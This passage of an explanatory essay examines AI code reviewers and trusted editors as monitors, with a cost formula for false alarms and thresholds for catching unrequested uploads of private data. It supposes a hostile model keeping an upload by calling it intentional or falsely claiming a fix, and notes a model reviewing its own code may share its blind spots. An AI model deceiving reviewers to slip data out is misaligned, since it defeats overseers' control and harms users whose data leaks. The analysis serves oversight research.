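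Unlike OpenAI's earlier critic models, this reviewer can search the whole project and run the code. In a test, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with these abilities than when it saw only the changed lines. Human raters also judged comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found fewer incorrect or unimportant comments from the model trained specifically for review than from GPT-5 with only the changed lines.

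The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI measured these figures itself. The uptake figures don't measure precision, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or change the code in response to a mistaken one.

Trębacz and colleagues take the similar uptake on human-written and Codex-written code as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But when they gave the reviewer code with problems that people had already confirmed, it found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when they limited its computation. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same things. A trusted editor would be a different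 model and might not share those blind spots, but it would also be weaker.

### The price of a false alarm

OpenAI chose to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. With p for the chance that a comment is correct, S for the cost it saves if it is, V for the cost of checking it and F for the damage done by a false alarm,

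value of a comment = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

The expected value of posting a comment is positive when p, its chance of being right, is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that a correct comment about an ordinary error saves a developer 60 minutes (S), checking any comment takes 5 minutes (V), and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes (F). With these invented numbers, the comment is worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right.

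An upload of private data could cost far more, say the equivalent of 10,000 minutes. The threshold then drops to 0.15%, or one correct warning in nearly 700. For a trusted editor that changes the program without asking anyone, V is zero but F is larger, because a false alarm can break working code. With F at 60 minutes, the thresholds are:

| | Ordinary error | Upload of private data |
|---|---|---|
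| **Comment that a person checks** | 21% | 0.15% |
| **Edit that nobody checks** | 50% | 0.6% |

Finding bugs and catching uploads therefore call for different settings. A reviewer tuned like OpenAI's would not report most low-confidence findings, which is sensible for bugs but dangerous for uploads. An editor tuned to catch uploads would make many changes that are not justified as repairs. An operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of fault, provided that the editor can tell them apart.

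Checking may also take more effort than reading a comment. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. They point out that a correct change can still be hard to review if it arrives without a reason, evidence of testing or a person responsible for it. The reviewer then has to supply what is missing. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments over agent-written code than over human-written code. In one long exchange, the agent offered to open a second pull request and then said it could not. An unexplained edit by a trusted model would create the same kind of work for whoever has to approve it.

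### Unwanted content in the records

None of these studies has a category for material that does not belong in the program. A comment about an unrequested upload might appear under functional defects, security or design, and if the developer deleted the upload, the comment would count as accepted like any other. Readers therefore cannot work out from the published totals how often AI reviewers catch such material.

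The kinds of comments reviewers made give some indirect evidence. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 31% of human comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code asked about the purpose or context of a change. One reviewer, for example, asked why the author was removing a credential. Asking why a line is there can reveal that nobody requested it. AI reviewers seldom asked such questions, since over 95% of their comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect.

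The replies would be harder to trust if the author were a hostile model. When developers rejected a comment, they most often said the code was intentional. That usually settles the matter if the developer is honest, but an untrusted model could give the same answer to keep its upload, or falsely claim to have fixed the problem. Trusted editing avoids this because the author has no say in the edit, but the editor then loses the explanations that correctly cleared up many false alarms.

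In the largest data set, one model very rarely reviewed another's code. Only 928 of its 278,790 conversations began with an AI reviewer commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent reviewed its own work.

The records also leave out the faults that no reviewer noticed. If developers act on 40 of 50 comments, uptake is 80%, whether the program had 40 faults or 400. Calculating the fix rate and the break rate requires knowing which programs were correct before and after the edit, which a comment thread doesn't show. Even OpenAI's test with known problems covered only those that people had already found, so a fault missed by both the reviewer and the people checking its work could not lower the score.
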